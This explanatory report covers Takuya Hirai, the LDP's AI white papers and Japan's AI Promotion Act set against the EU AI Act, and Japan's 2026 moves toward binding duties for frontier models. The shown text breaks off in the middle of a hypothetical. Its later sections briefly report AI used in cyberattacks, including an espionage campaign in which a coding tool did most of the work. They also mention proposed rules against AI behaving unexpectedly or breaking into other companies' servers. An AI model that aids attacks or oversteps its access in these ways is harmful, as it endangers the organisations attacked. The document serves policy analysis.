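# Takuya Hirai's case for light-touch AI regulation and the contrast with the EU model

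## Who is Takuya Hirai, and how do Japan's AI law and the EU's differ?

Takuya Hirai is a Japanese politician who became the country's first digital minister in September 2021. He now heads the digital policy body of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the years since 1955. Since April 2023 that body has published a series of AI white papers, which set the goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The papers long favoured guidelines and existing law over binding rules like those the European Union adopted in 2024. Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed an AI law in May 2025 that took the same approach as the papers, but in 2026 both the party and the government began to move toward binding duties for the most capable models.

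### Hirai and the LDP digital headquarters

Hirai entered the lower house in 2000 and has worked on technology policy for much of the time since 2009. His official profile, *HIRAI Takuya* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan), lists two terms as chair of the LDP's IT strategy committee, a period as IT minister from October 2018, and the chair of the party's special committee on digital policy from October 2019. In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga brought him back into the cabinet to lead digital reform. The Digital Agency, created to modernise the state's own systems, opened on 1 September 2021 with Hirai as its minister. He held that post for 33 days, until Suga's cabinet left office on 4 October.

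The special committee that Hirai had chaired became the Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society in September 2020, according to a chart on taroyamada.jp (2022), the website of the LDP lawmaker Taro Yamada. This is the LDP's digital headquarters, which by October 2026 was called the AI and Digital Society headquarters. Hirai was its head by May 2023 and still held the post when TEAMZ's *平井 卓也*, a conference biography, was written. The biography counts nine election wins, so it dates from after the October 2024 general election.

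A paper from the headquarters has no legal force, but the first AI white paper shows how one can become policy. A project team inside the headquarters drafted it, and the LDP's Policy Research Council, which settles the party's positions, approved it, making it official party policy. The team handed it to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May 2023, according to a party notice that Nishio reposted in translation in *AI web3 White Paper*. Ministries could then take up its proposals in plans, which need cabinet approval, and in bills, which need the approval of both the cabinet and the Diet.

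The headquarters also sends the government a broader yearly proposal called Digital Nippon. The Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル・ニッポン2023* (2023) credits these proposals with helping to bring about Japan's basic law on cybersecurity and the Digital Agency. That is the party's own account of its influence, but there is overlap between the people who make the proposals and those who receive them. According to the Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025), the headquarters delivered the 2025 edition to a minister, Masaaki Taira, who had chaired the project team behind the first AI white paper.

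Taira and Akihisa Shiozaki, an LDP lawmaker and lawyer, were the white papers' chief drafters. Taira was digital minister from October 2024 to October 2025. Under the next prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, he became acting head of the headquarters (the head's stand-in) and chair of its subcommittee on AI and web3 (blockchain-based services), as bitbank's *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に* reported. The subcommittee is named on the cover of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). Taira told a conference in May 2026 that when he creates a project team, "it almost becomes national policy", according to Washinmura's *Former Digital Minister Masaaki Taira* (2026).

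Hirai leads this organisation, but colleagues wrote the papers. The papers are good evidence of what the party agreed to under his leadership, but weaker evidence of his own views. His speeches and interviews are a better guide to those.

### Four terms

*Soft law* means guidelines and codes that the state issues but cannot enforce with penalties. The main Japanese example is the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024 and updated in March 2025. *Hard law* means statutory duties that the state can enforce through orders, fines or prosecution.

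*Ex-ante rules* are duties that a company must meet before it sells or uses a product, even if no one has been harmed. For example, a carmaker needs approval for a new model before selling it. A law that holds drivers responsible for crashes they cause is also hard law, but it applies only after a crash. A government can therefore reject ex-ante rules for AI and still punish harm caused by AI.

*Agile governance* means setting goals rather than detailed rules, and revising the means often as technology and evidence change. The rationale, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, is that rigid advance rules soon go out of date in a fast-moving field. Writers on Japan often conflate agile governance with soft law. Ichikawa (2025), in *Japan's AI Governance Strategy*, describes the country's policy as an agile "soft-law approach". But agile governance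 can also involve binding law, since a legislature could make a goal binding and leave the means open. The LDP digital headquarters kept the term in its 2026 proposal, which put forward "responsible agile governance", according to the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on "Digital Nippon 2026" from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It is legally binding, and many of its rules apply before any harm has occurred. It sorts AI systems by how risky their uses are. Most systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games, carry little or no risk and face no new rules.

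At the other end, the EU's law prohibits nine practices. The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes the list, which includes social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

High-risk systems are legal but are subject to the strictest rules. They include AI used in hiring, exam scoring, credit decisions, policing, border control and the courts, as well as AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must assess and reduce its risks, use good-quality data, build in logging and human oversight, and write technical documentation that authorities can use to check compliance.

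Transparency duties apply more widely. People must be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot, and makers of generative AI must make its output identifiable as AI-generated. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Providers of these models must provide information about training content and comply with copyright law. If a model may pose "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and mitigate that risk.

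The maximum EU fine depends on the breach. Bird & Bird's *Japan's New AI Act*, a law firm's comparison of the two systems, lists €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice. For breaches of the high-risk duties, Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?* gives €15 million or 3%. For large companies, the maximum is whichever amount is higher.

The EU has already changed the timetable once. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late, and many of the national supervisory authorities were not in place on time. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. The recitals of this law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), acknowledge that these delays had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The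 amendment kept the Act's structure and added the ban on non-consensual sexual images. The dates are now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems sold before August 2026 |
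| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone uses such as hiring, education and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys (originally 2 August 2027) |

### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Promotion Act is far shorter than the EU's law, with 28 articles, most of which give tasks to the government. The Diet passed it on 28 May 2025, and it has applied in full since September of that year. The official summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, starts from two problems: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many citizens worry about it. The aims it lists include becoming "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI", which is close to the language of the LDP's white papers.

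The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters inside the cabinet, separate from the LDP's. The prime minister chairs it, and all other ministers are members. It drafts a basic plan for AI, which takes effect when the cabinet approves it. The government must also issue guidelines in keeping with international norms, and support research, shared computing facilities and training.

The law addresses companies mainly in Article 7. Any business that develops, provides or uses AI "is to endeavor" to use it to become more efficient and create new industries, and "must cooperate" with national and local government measures, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). Commentators differ on how much this demands. The Future of Privacy Forum treats it as a duty of best efforts, but the official text is firmer, because universities and citizens need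 only "endeavor to cooperate" while businesses "must cooperate". The difference has little practical effect, since no article attaches any consequence to a refusal.

Under Article 16 of Japan's AI law, the government studies trends in AI and analyses cases where its misuse has infringed people's rights. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". The article does not let the government demand a company's documents, enter its offices or order a product off the market. By contrast, for systems that the European Commission's AI Office supervises directly, the amended EU Act lets the office inspect premises, copy records and seal rooms.

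Japan's government could publicly name offending companies in serious cases, according to Japanese press reports cited by the Future of Privacy Forum. That might hurt the companies in a business culture that prizes reputation. Article 16 does not mention naming companies, so officials would have to rely on its general wording about information and other measures.

The Act contains no penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum groups it with the EU's law as "hard law" because it is a statute, but under the definitions above it affects companies as soft law does. The Act also requires the government to review how the law is working, taking international trends into account, and to take further steps if it finds them necessary, but sets no date for the review. A Cabinet Office expert group (below, the 2026 working group) began such a review in October 2026.

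AI in Japan is still subject to other laws. The government designed the Act to work alongside the criminal code and industry-specific laws, and Bird & Bird stress that unlawful conduct involving AI still carries the penalties in those laws. A hospital that feeds patient records into a model must obey personal data law, a company that sells copies of protected works must obey copyright law even if a machine made them, and a bank's lending model is subject to banking supervision.

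### One product under both laws

A hypothetical company sells employers in Osaka and Munich software that screens job applicants. The program reads CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and gives the employer a ranked list.

In the EU this is a high-risk system, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers recruitment. According to guidance on the European Commission's help desk for the Act, a similar program that ranks candidates for a public employment agency is on the list and does not qualify for the Act's exception for some less influential tools. The seller can't avoid the classification by leaving the final decision to a recruiter, because a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, as *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains.

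As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to the company. From 2 December 2027, before it puts a new screening product on the EU market, it must test for discriminatory results and deal with them, check the quality of its training data, build in logs and a way for recruiters to oversee the ranking, and write the documentation. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the product and report serious incidents. The employer in Munich has its own duties, including having a person oversee the system. The Act would still apply if the company moved its headquarters to Japan because, as the law firm Cooley points out, it covers anyone who sells into the EU or whose system's output people use there.

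One large gap in the high-risk duties is that they don't apply to a version already on the market before the deadline until its design changes significantly. Cooley reads the rule as letting the company keep selling that version to new customers. The exemption may not last long for software that changes often, and it ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest if the customers are public authorities.

A company that ignores the duties faces orders to correct the product and a fine. The maximum fine is normally €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for smaller firms it is whichever is lower. The Omnibus extended this concession to "small mid-caps", firms with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover. For a company with 400 staff and a turnover of €100 million, the change reduced the maximum fine from €15 million to €3 million.

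The same product can go on sale in Osaka immediately. The AI Promotion Act has no list of high-risk uses, so the company has no assessment to complete and no deadline to meet. The AI Guidelines for Business recommend that it deal with bias and be open about how the system works, but following them is voluntary. The duty to cooperate has applied since June 2025, but it requires the company to act only when the government takes a measure that calls for cooperation.

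According to Bird & Bird, the government plans to research gender discrimination in AI-powered personnel decisions, which include hiring. If that research found that the company's program marked women down, officials could advise the company to fix it, and perhaps tell the public. If the company still refused, officials could do nothing more under the AI Promotion Act and would have to turn to other laws. They could use the personal data law if the company had mishandled applicants' information, or the equal employment opportunity law. The latter's ban on sex discrimination in recruitment binds the employer who used the ranking rather than the firm that sold it.

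## Why does Hirai say Japan should be the easiest country for AI?

On 13 October 2026, Hirai's headquarters held its first meeting under its new name and questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, about cyberattacks that use AI. *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合 AI使ったサイバー攻撃でアンソロピック幹部から聴取* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Hirai said it was extremely likely that AI had played a part in recent attacks. His remark concerns security and does not show how he would weigh guidelines against binding rules.

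The reasons for making Japan the easiest country for AI come from the white papers, Taira, cabinet ministers and government advisers. It is unclear which of those reasons Hirai himself finds persuasive.

### The slogan

The party's AI project team subtitled its second white paper, of 11 April 2024, 世界一AIフレンドリーな国へ ("toward the world's most AI-friendly country"). In the summary edition, 自民党's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the team called the first paper, of April 2023, the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI. It reported that the government had carried out or was carrying out most of that paper's proposals. According to the full text of the 2024 paper, these included a new national strategy, a central body to direct AI policy and stronger foundations for development.

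Taira brought the phrase into government as digital minister. In early 2025, he told the AI Strategy Council, a government expert panel, that Japan sought to be the world's most AI-friendly country by minimising risk and maximising benefit. He called this stance unshakable, according to Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes.

The slogan's wording changed when the government used it for the AI Promotion Act. The Japanese outline of the act from the Prime Minister's Office (首相官邸), *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, has 最もAIを開発・活用しやすい国へ, "toward the country where AI is easiest to develop and use". Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, put the same words at the top of his July 2025 slides, and a draft of the AI Basic Plan late that year included them in the title of its opening chapter. In a 2026 draft, that chapter's title is only "basic concept", but this change alone doesn't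 show that the government had dropped the aim.

The party used the English word "AI-friendly", spelled in Japanese script, and the government later chose plainer Japanese. The official English outline from Japanese Law Translation then went back to "friendliest". "Friendly" suggests a government's attitude to an industry, whereas "easy to develop and use" describes what people such as nurses or town hall clerks can do. Few rules might make AI easier to use, but so might cheap computing power, trained staff or clear rules on who pays when something goes wrong. Using the slogan therefore doesn't commit anyone to soft law. In the 2024 summary, the project team paired making AI easy to develop and use with making it safe, and argued that safety encourages use.

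### From the slogan to light rules

The case for guidelines needs further premises, and some of them support it better than others.

The starting point is that Japan lags. The government's outline of the AI bill, 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, put Japan twelfth in the world for private AI investment in 2023, with about $700 million against $67.2 billion in the United States. The gap in use was also wide:

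| | Japan | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 35% | 46% | 56% |
| Companies using it in their work | 47% | 73% | 85% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 39% | 30% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 65% | 67% | 56% |

The first two rows show Japan's lag but not its cause. Japan had no AI statute when researchers gathered these figures, so strict AI law can't explain why so few people used AI. Germany's lead doesn't show that EU rules are harmless either, because the EU AI Act came into force only in August 2024. The last two rows suggest that people in Japan may hold back partly because they don't trust the protection they have. If so, some rules could increase use. The government drew on both sets of figures when it argued that Japan needed an AI law.

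The lag matters more because Japan's workforce is shrinking. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population fell by about a fifth, or some 15 million people, in 30 years, according to Cabinet Office slides from July 2026. The slides also include an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working time, equivalent to about 12 million workers. In the English edition of its AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office (2026) cites "acute labor shortages across regions" as a reason to promote AI use early.

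This is a good argument for considering the harm done by delay. A rule that holds up a useful product for a year does more damage in a country short of carers than in one with plenty. But it doesn't follow that the product should be sold unchecked. The 12 million figure includes the effect of self-driving vehicles, and Japan requires approval for new car models. The shortage may be a better argument for quick approvals than for requiring none, particularly where a faulty product would create more work for the staff it was meant to relieve.

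The project team's main theme in 2024 was speed. It called the period after the first white paper "Stage II" and wrote that nobody could predict the following year accurately or in detail. It therefore concluded that safety policy should rest on voluntary action by companies, with soft law and "the minimum necessary hard law". Even the paper with the most AI-friendly subtitle left room for binding duties, and a party team had already outlined some for frontier AI that February.

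Fast change is a strong reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, since a law that prescribes a particular test may soon prescribe the wrong one. But a statute could require only the result, such as a hiring tool that does not discriminate, so fast change is a weaker reason to avoid statutes altogether. Seven members of the government's regulatory reform council recommended something close to this in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (落合, 中室 and colleagues, 2026), which called for a move from detailed specifications to rules about performance and outcomes. They added that reform should not simply loosen rules, but should include new or stronger ones where the risk requires them. Under outcome-based rules, a company can find it hard to know in advance what will satisfy the regulator. The members also asked for more legal predictability for AI businesses.

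Another premise is that existing law already covers many of the harms. Kiuchi defended this premise in the Diet on 27 May 2025, the day before the AI Promotion Act passed. Toshiko Takeya of Komeito, then the LDP's coalition partner, asked whether the bill could help prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material and private sexual images. Kiuchi pointed to the criminal code and the laws on child pornography and revenge pornography, according to 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, a digest of Diet debates. He said that where those laws were hard to apply and people's rights were at risk, the government could investigate under the new Act and offer guidance, advice and information.

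The premise holds for acts that are already crimes, because fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. But the answer is weakest in the cases Takeya was worried about. If existing law doesn't cover an image, the fallback is advice, and someone who makes such images on purpose is unlikely to follow it. According to the digest, Kiuchi's answer set no time limit for getting an image removed and no test for when findings should lead to new legislation. Existing law also tends to depend on someone noticing the harm. A job applicant ranked low by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved, and so may never complain.

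Taira has made the argument about foreign developers most directly. As chair of the project team, he said Japan would have "as few regulations as possible" and that overseas technology companies often asked about this, according to CoinGeek's *Japan adopts friendly stance toward AI to attract global investments*. Their questions are evidence that companies care about regulation, but not that it decides where they invest. A developer that moved to Japan would also still have to follow the EU's law if it wanted European customers.

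Any advantage Japan gets from light rules also depends on how strict other countries are, and its competitors began to loosen their rules in 2025. *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 emphasised removing regulatory barriers. The European Commission's president promised to reduce bureaucratic hurdles, according to CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. A developer choosing between Tokyo and California gains little from Japan's approach if US federal rules are equally light.

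### Agile governance in practice

Supporters of soft law answer the criticism that guidelines leave everything to companies by describing a cycle in which the government sets a goal, issues guidance on how to reach it, observes the results and revises the guidance. Hiroki Habuka, a Japanese professor who writes on AI policy for CSIS, presented agile governance as a foundation of the country's digital policy in CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025).

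The AI Guidelines for Business have been revised more than once. Their goals date from March 2019, when the Cabinet Office published its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The communications ministry issued separate guidance in August 2019, and the economy ministry, METI, issued governance guidelines that reached version 1.1 in January 2022, according to a CSIS (2025) timeline. After generative AI spread quickly, the two ministries combined their guidance in version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. They issued version 1.1 eleven months later, and version 1.2 is dated 31 March 2026 (METI, 2026).

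Two revisions in two years is a good pace for official guidance, and neither needed a vote in the Diet. But legislation can also be amended fairly quickly. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force eight months later, although it mostly moved deadlines and simplified duties rather than changing the Act's basic approach.

Observation is the harder step. Officials can consult companies and academics, but companies have much more reason to report rules that get in their way than harm caused by their own products. Without the power to demand documents, officials could revise the text every year and still not know whether anyone was following it. Agile governance may therefore need some hard law, such as a duty to report serious incidents, which would make the cycle work better without dictating how companies build their products.

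### The Hiroshima AI Process

The papers did not assume that each country would write its own guidance from scratch. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) describes how Japan used its 2023 chairmanship of the G7 group of rich democracies to launch the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The voluntary code asks developers, among other things, to assess and reduce risks before and after release, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, share information about incidents and invest in security.

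Prime Minister Takaichi traces the idea back to 2016, when Japan was also chairing the G7. In *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ* (高市, 2026), she recalls proposing an international discussion of principles for AI development that year as communications minister. About 70 countries and regions now support the Hiroshima Process through its "Friends Group", according to a Japanese government statement on AI governance.

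In Kiuchi's 2025 slides, the government planned to write guidelines in line with the Hiroshima Process, and businesses were to cooperate with them. Takaichi stresses interoperability in her message, meaning that different countries' systems of governance can work together. The attraction for a developer is that one risk assessment might be enough for Japan, the UK and Canada, where separate national laws could require three.

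Common principles can spare companies some duplication, but they can't replace detailed national rules. A principle that developers should identify and reduce risks doesn't determine how large a gap between men's and women's scores a hiring program may show. Without a regulator or a standards body, the company will usually decide. The code is also for developers of advanced systems, so it gives little guidance to an employer who buys a simple screening tool. A country can also support the process and have binding law, as G7 members France, Germany and Italy do under the EU AI Act.

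### The complaint about the EU

Yutaka Matsuo, the AI researcher who chaired the AI Strategy Council, made the bluntest criticism of the EU. He told Reuters that its rules were "a little too strict" and that complying with some of them was "almost impossible", according to CoinGeek's *Japan to shun impossible EU AI regulations, leans toward soft approach*. Matsuo was advising the government, not speaking for Hirai or the party, and the EU had not yet finished its law. Training data was a disputed point at the time, and the final law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used, not a list of every work.

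"Strict" fairly describes the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but not the whole Act, since most AI systems face no new rules. In the first CoinGeek article, Ken Kumagai, a partner at the accounting firm KPMG, says the EU "takes a very harsh view of big tech companies". That fits the extra duties for models with systemic risk, which only the largest developers are likely to build. But the high-risk duties depend on what a product is for, whoever makes it, so they also apply to a firm with 40 staff that sells hiring software.

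The two sides also agree on sorting AI by risk. The project team's 2024 proposals also called for companies to take a "risk-based" approach to AI risks. They differ on who judges the risk and when. *Can Japan teach Europe how to balance AI development with democratic values?*, a podcast by the European think tank ECDPM featuring Habuka, contrasts Japan's agile approach with the EU's requirements in advance. This is a more accurate criticism than calling the EU's law harsh. When rules are set in advance, every company in a high-risk category pays for compliance, including those whose products would never have hurt anyone. The EU's admission in 2026 that the burden was heavier than expected partly supports this criticism. How much weight it deserves depends on the harm. A company can easily correct a chatbot's mistake about a delivery date afterwards, but a person wrongly refused a job or a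 loan may not get a second chance.

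## How did the position move toward binding duties for frontier AI?

Advisers to Hirai's party sketched a binding law for frontier AI in February 2024, more than two and a half years before the government outlined one. In the meantime, the government chose a law without penalties. The party returned to the idea of penalties in May 2026, as concern about AI-assisted cyberattacks grew.

### The February 2024 concept paper

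The LDP's AI project team had a working group that included outside experts. Five of them, four lawyers and a professor, outlined a "Basic Act for the Promotion of Responsible AI" in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024). They wrote as volunteers, so the paper was a proposal to the party rather than party policy.

The drafters saw the EU, the United States and China all moving toward binding law for powerful models, and described two ways Japan could suffer if it did not do the same. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima Process offers a frontier model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the other, a large American developer normally shares information voluntarily, but when something goes wrong, it answers the American and European authorities first because they can compel it to, and the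 damage spreads while Japan waits.

The drafters proposed that the government designate the developers of foundation models above a certain scale. Those companies would have to test their models for dangerous abilities in high-risk areas, share information about risks with the government and each other, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and help outsiders find and report flaws. They would also have to tell users when they were dealing with generative AI, publish their models' abilities and limits, and support research on risks to society. The drafters took all seven duties from voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made in the United States.

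The statute would have stated these duties only in general terms and left companies or industry bodies to write the detailed standards, a form of agile governance with binding goals. Developers would report regularly to the government or to a body such as AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, and officials could inspect their premises after an incident. Companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order would face financial or criminal penalties. The drafters didn't specify the size of the penalties or how to measure a model's scale, and the government still hasn't settled how to measure scale.

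### The lighter course of 2025

The government also considered binding law. A paper by its AI strategy team, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (AI戦略チーム, 2024), had a separate section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. From July 2024, a government study group met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. Its interim report (中間とりまとめ) of 4 February 2025, written jointly with the AI Strategy Council, did not recommend designating developers or imposing penalties.

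The 2024 drafters worried about what Japan couldn't find out about frontier models. The panels had started from different concerns, Japan's lag in AI and public unease about the technology, according to the official summary of the interim report. They thought existing laws and internationally agreed guidelines could meet most of the need, and for the rest they proposed the voluntary measures that the AI Promotion Act later adopted. They also recommended studying the system further once these measures were in place, so they had not permanently ruled out binding law.

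The concept paper's main American example was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked two weeks before the interim report came out. The revocation weakened one of the paper's premises, but the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced the panels.

Three of the concept paper's five drafters, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, were panel members and attended the February meeting, according to the attendance list in AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). A change of experts therefore doesn't explain the lighter course.

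The concept paper had one part on promoting AI, with research grants, training and a stronger AISI, and another on supervising frontier developers. The party later described the paper as the foundation of the AI Promotion Act, but this is only half right, because the Act resembles the first part much more than the second.

### White Paper 2.0

In April 2026 Japan still looked set to keep its soft-law approach. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) described that spring's guidelines for companies as a continuation of it. On 19 May a subcommittee of Hirai's headquarters published the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (AI White Paper 2.0, 2026), whose fifth chapter is titled "From 'More or Less Regulation' to 'Designing Trust'".

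According to the chapter, AI agents now place orders, sign contracts and control machines, so their failures can injure people as well as spread bad information. The subcommittee wanted to combine rulemaking with technical controls, audits and better public understanding of AI, because it thought that asking whether rules should be stricter or looser was no longer enough.

The biggest change was in the party's view of when to legislate. Japanese lawmakers usually begin work on a bill after serious harm has made the need for one clear, and the subcommittee wrote that this practice "must be fundamentally reconsidered". The party now cited the speed of AI progress as a reason to update hard law sooner, although in 2024 it had cited that speed as a reason to rely mainly on voluntary action.

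The specific proposals were more cautious. The subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to "examine" penalties for "bad-faith operators" that ignore requests under Article 16, the AI Promotion Act's provision on investigation and advice. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, accurately summarised this as the "possible introduction of fines". The subcommittee wanted to avoid the concept paper's second scenario, in which Japan knows less in an emergency than the United States, Europe or China. It also asked officials to keep considering whether providers of AI especially important to society should report on their safety arrangements.

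These proposals would not have required anyone to make a model safer. But the penalties could have applied far beyond frontier AI, because the subcommittee also wanted officials to use Article 16 against services that often produce copyright-infringing output. The government's later draft applies to fewer companies and places heavier requirements on them.

### Cyberattacks and the October 2026 hearing

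White Paper 2.0 gives two examples of the growing threat from cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its AI for espionage. According to 春夏冬, the company judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-backed group had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations, and estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. In April 2026, it emerged that Anthropic's Mythos model could find many unknown flaws in major software, and the company held back the model's general release.

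Cyberattacks are difficult to prevent through soft law because the attacker won't follow guidelines and may be in a country where Japanese police can't reach them. The victim may never have used AI. The company providing the model is therefore best placed to prevent the attack.

The government moved in the same direction as the party. On 19 June, only about six months after adopting its AI Basic Plan, it released a draft revision. The draft stressed the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks and called for more cooperation with foreign governments and developers, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks*.

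Hirai's headquarters took up the same threat at its hearing with Jack Clark on 13 October. Hirai linked AI to recent attacks and said that people who routinely use AI and people who don't will differ in how they perceive it and in their sense of danger. Lawmakers at the meeting asked for closer cooperation between Anthropic, AISI and the government's National Cybersecurity Office, according to 春夏冬's account of the party's notice. The cooperation they asked for needs no new law.

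Anthropic's chief executive had spoken at the headquarters a year earlier, so the headquarters already knew the company. Anthropic has good evidence on misuse of its own products, but the new law would probably cover the company. Its account of the threat is therefore useful to lawmakers but is not a neutral guide to how they should respond.

Nine days after the hearing, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara told the digital minister to proceed with a review of AI-related law, including the AI Promotion Act, and to strengthen AISI, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

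### The working group's design

The 2026 working group first met on 28 October. Its seven members include Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* by 日本時事新聞 (2026), an online newspaper separate from the news agency Jiji Press. Akihisa Shiozaki, a chief drafter of the party's white papers, opened the meeting as state minister at the Cabinet Office. He said that debating only whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer adequate, much as White Paper 2.0 had argued.

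At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials proposed dividing the field by the capability of the AI and the type of risk:

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a set level of performance | Strong need for hard law | Existing law and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing law and guidelines | Existing law and guidelines |

The specified risks are those that have become much more prominent since 2025. They include misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that causes serious disruption. The new duties would not cover a biased hiring program, even if it affected many people.

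A fuller outline followed on 18 November, which 日本時事新聞 describes in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る*. Providers of AI services in the top-left cell would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer government requests for information. The government could recommend improvements and then order them. AISI would get a larger role.

Penalties would apply only to companies that disobey an order or fail to report. The outline calls these penalties "indirect" because developing a dangerous model or neglecting its safeguards would not be punishable in itself. The outline keeps the policy of promoting AI and rejects regulating its development or use as such.

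A foreign provider would be covered if people in Japan used its service to a certain extent. Officials would consider exempting specialised services that pose little risk by design. Companies that only build another firm's model into their products might also be exempt from the full duties, since the original provider is better placed to make the model safe.

The outline's only evidence from the AI Promotion Act's first year is that some companies didn't cooperate with government investigations under Article 16. It doesn't name the companies or describe the investigations, so it is hard to tell how serious the refusals were. Still, they show that the concern in the concept paper about being left without information was realistic.

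On 27 November the government outlined a draft bill along these lines. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Two days later, *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relayed further details from the Japanese news agency Kyodo. Providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about matters such as attack methods and making biological weapons, and prevent it from accidentally breaking into other companies' servers. The amendment would not penalise users.

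The government plans to publish its full reform plan by the end of 2026, according to an earlier Kyodo report in IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026). The amendment would then need the Diet's approval.

### Which models count as frontier AI?

The government has not yet set the performance level at which the duties would begin. Officials gave the working group a comparison with foreign laws that use training compute, the total number of calculations a developer performs to train a model.

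| | EU AI Act | California and similar US state laws | Japan's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | Undecided level of performance, plus use in Japan |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million | Undecided |

California's threshold is ten times as high as the EU's, so it covers fewer models. Either threshold helps a developer predict whether it will have legal duties, because it can estimate its compute before training starts. The EU's threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

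Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. At the working group's first meeting, a member argued that the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall, so Japan should also classify models by measured capability. Otherwise, a developer that found a more efficient way to train a dangerous model could stay below the compute threshold.

AISI already does some of this measurement. In one evaluation of how well models develop attack code, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 points out of 16, and GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, averaged 2.80, according to an article cited by 春夏冬. Such scores are more closely related than compute to the harm the law is meant to prevent, but someone still has to decide which score is dangerous. A developer also learns a model's score only after building it, and weak testing can miss an ability that attackers later find. Regulators could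 avoid some of the problems of each method by using compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which to regulate.

### A model that can help attackers

Suppose an American company sells a coding assistant that is popular in Japan. AISI finds that the assistant can write working attacks on software used by hospitals, though nobody has attacked a hospital yet.

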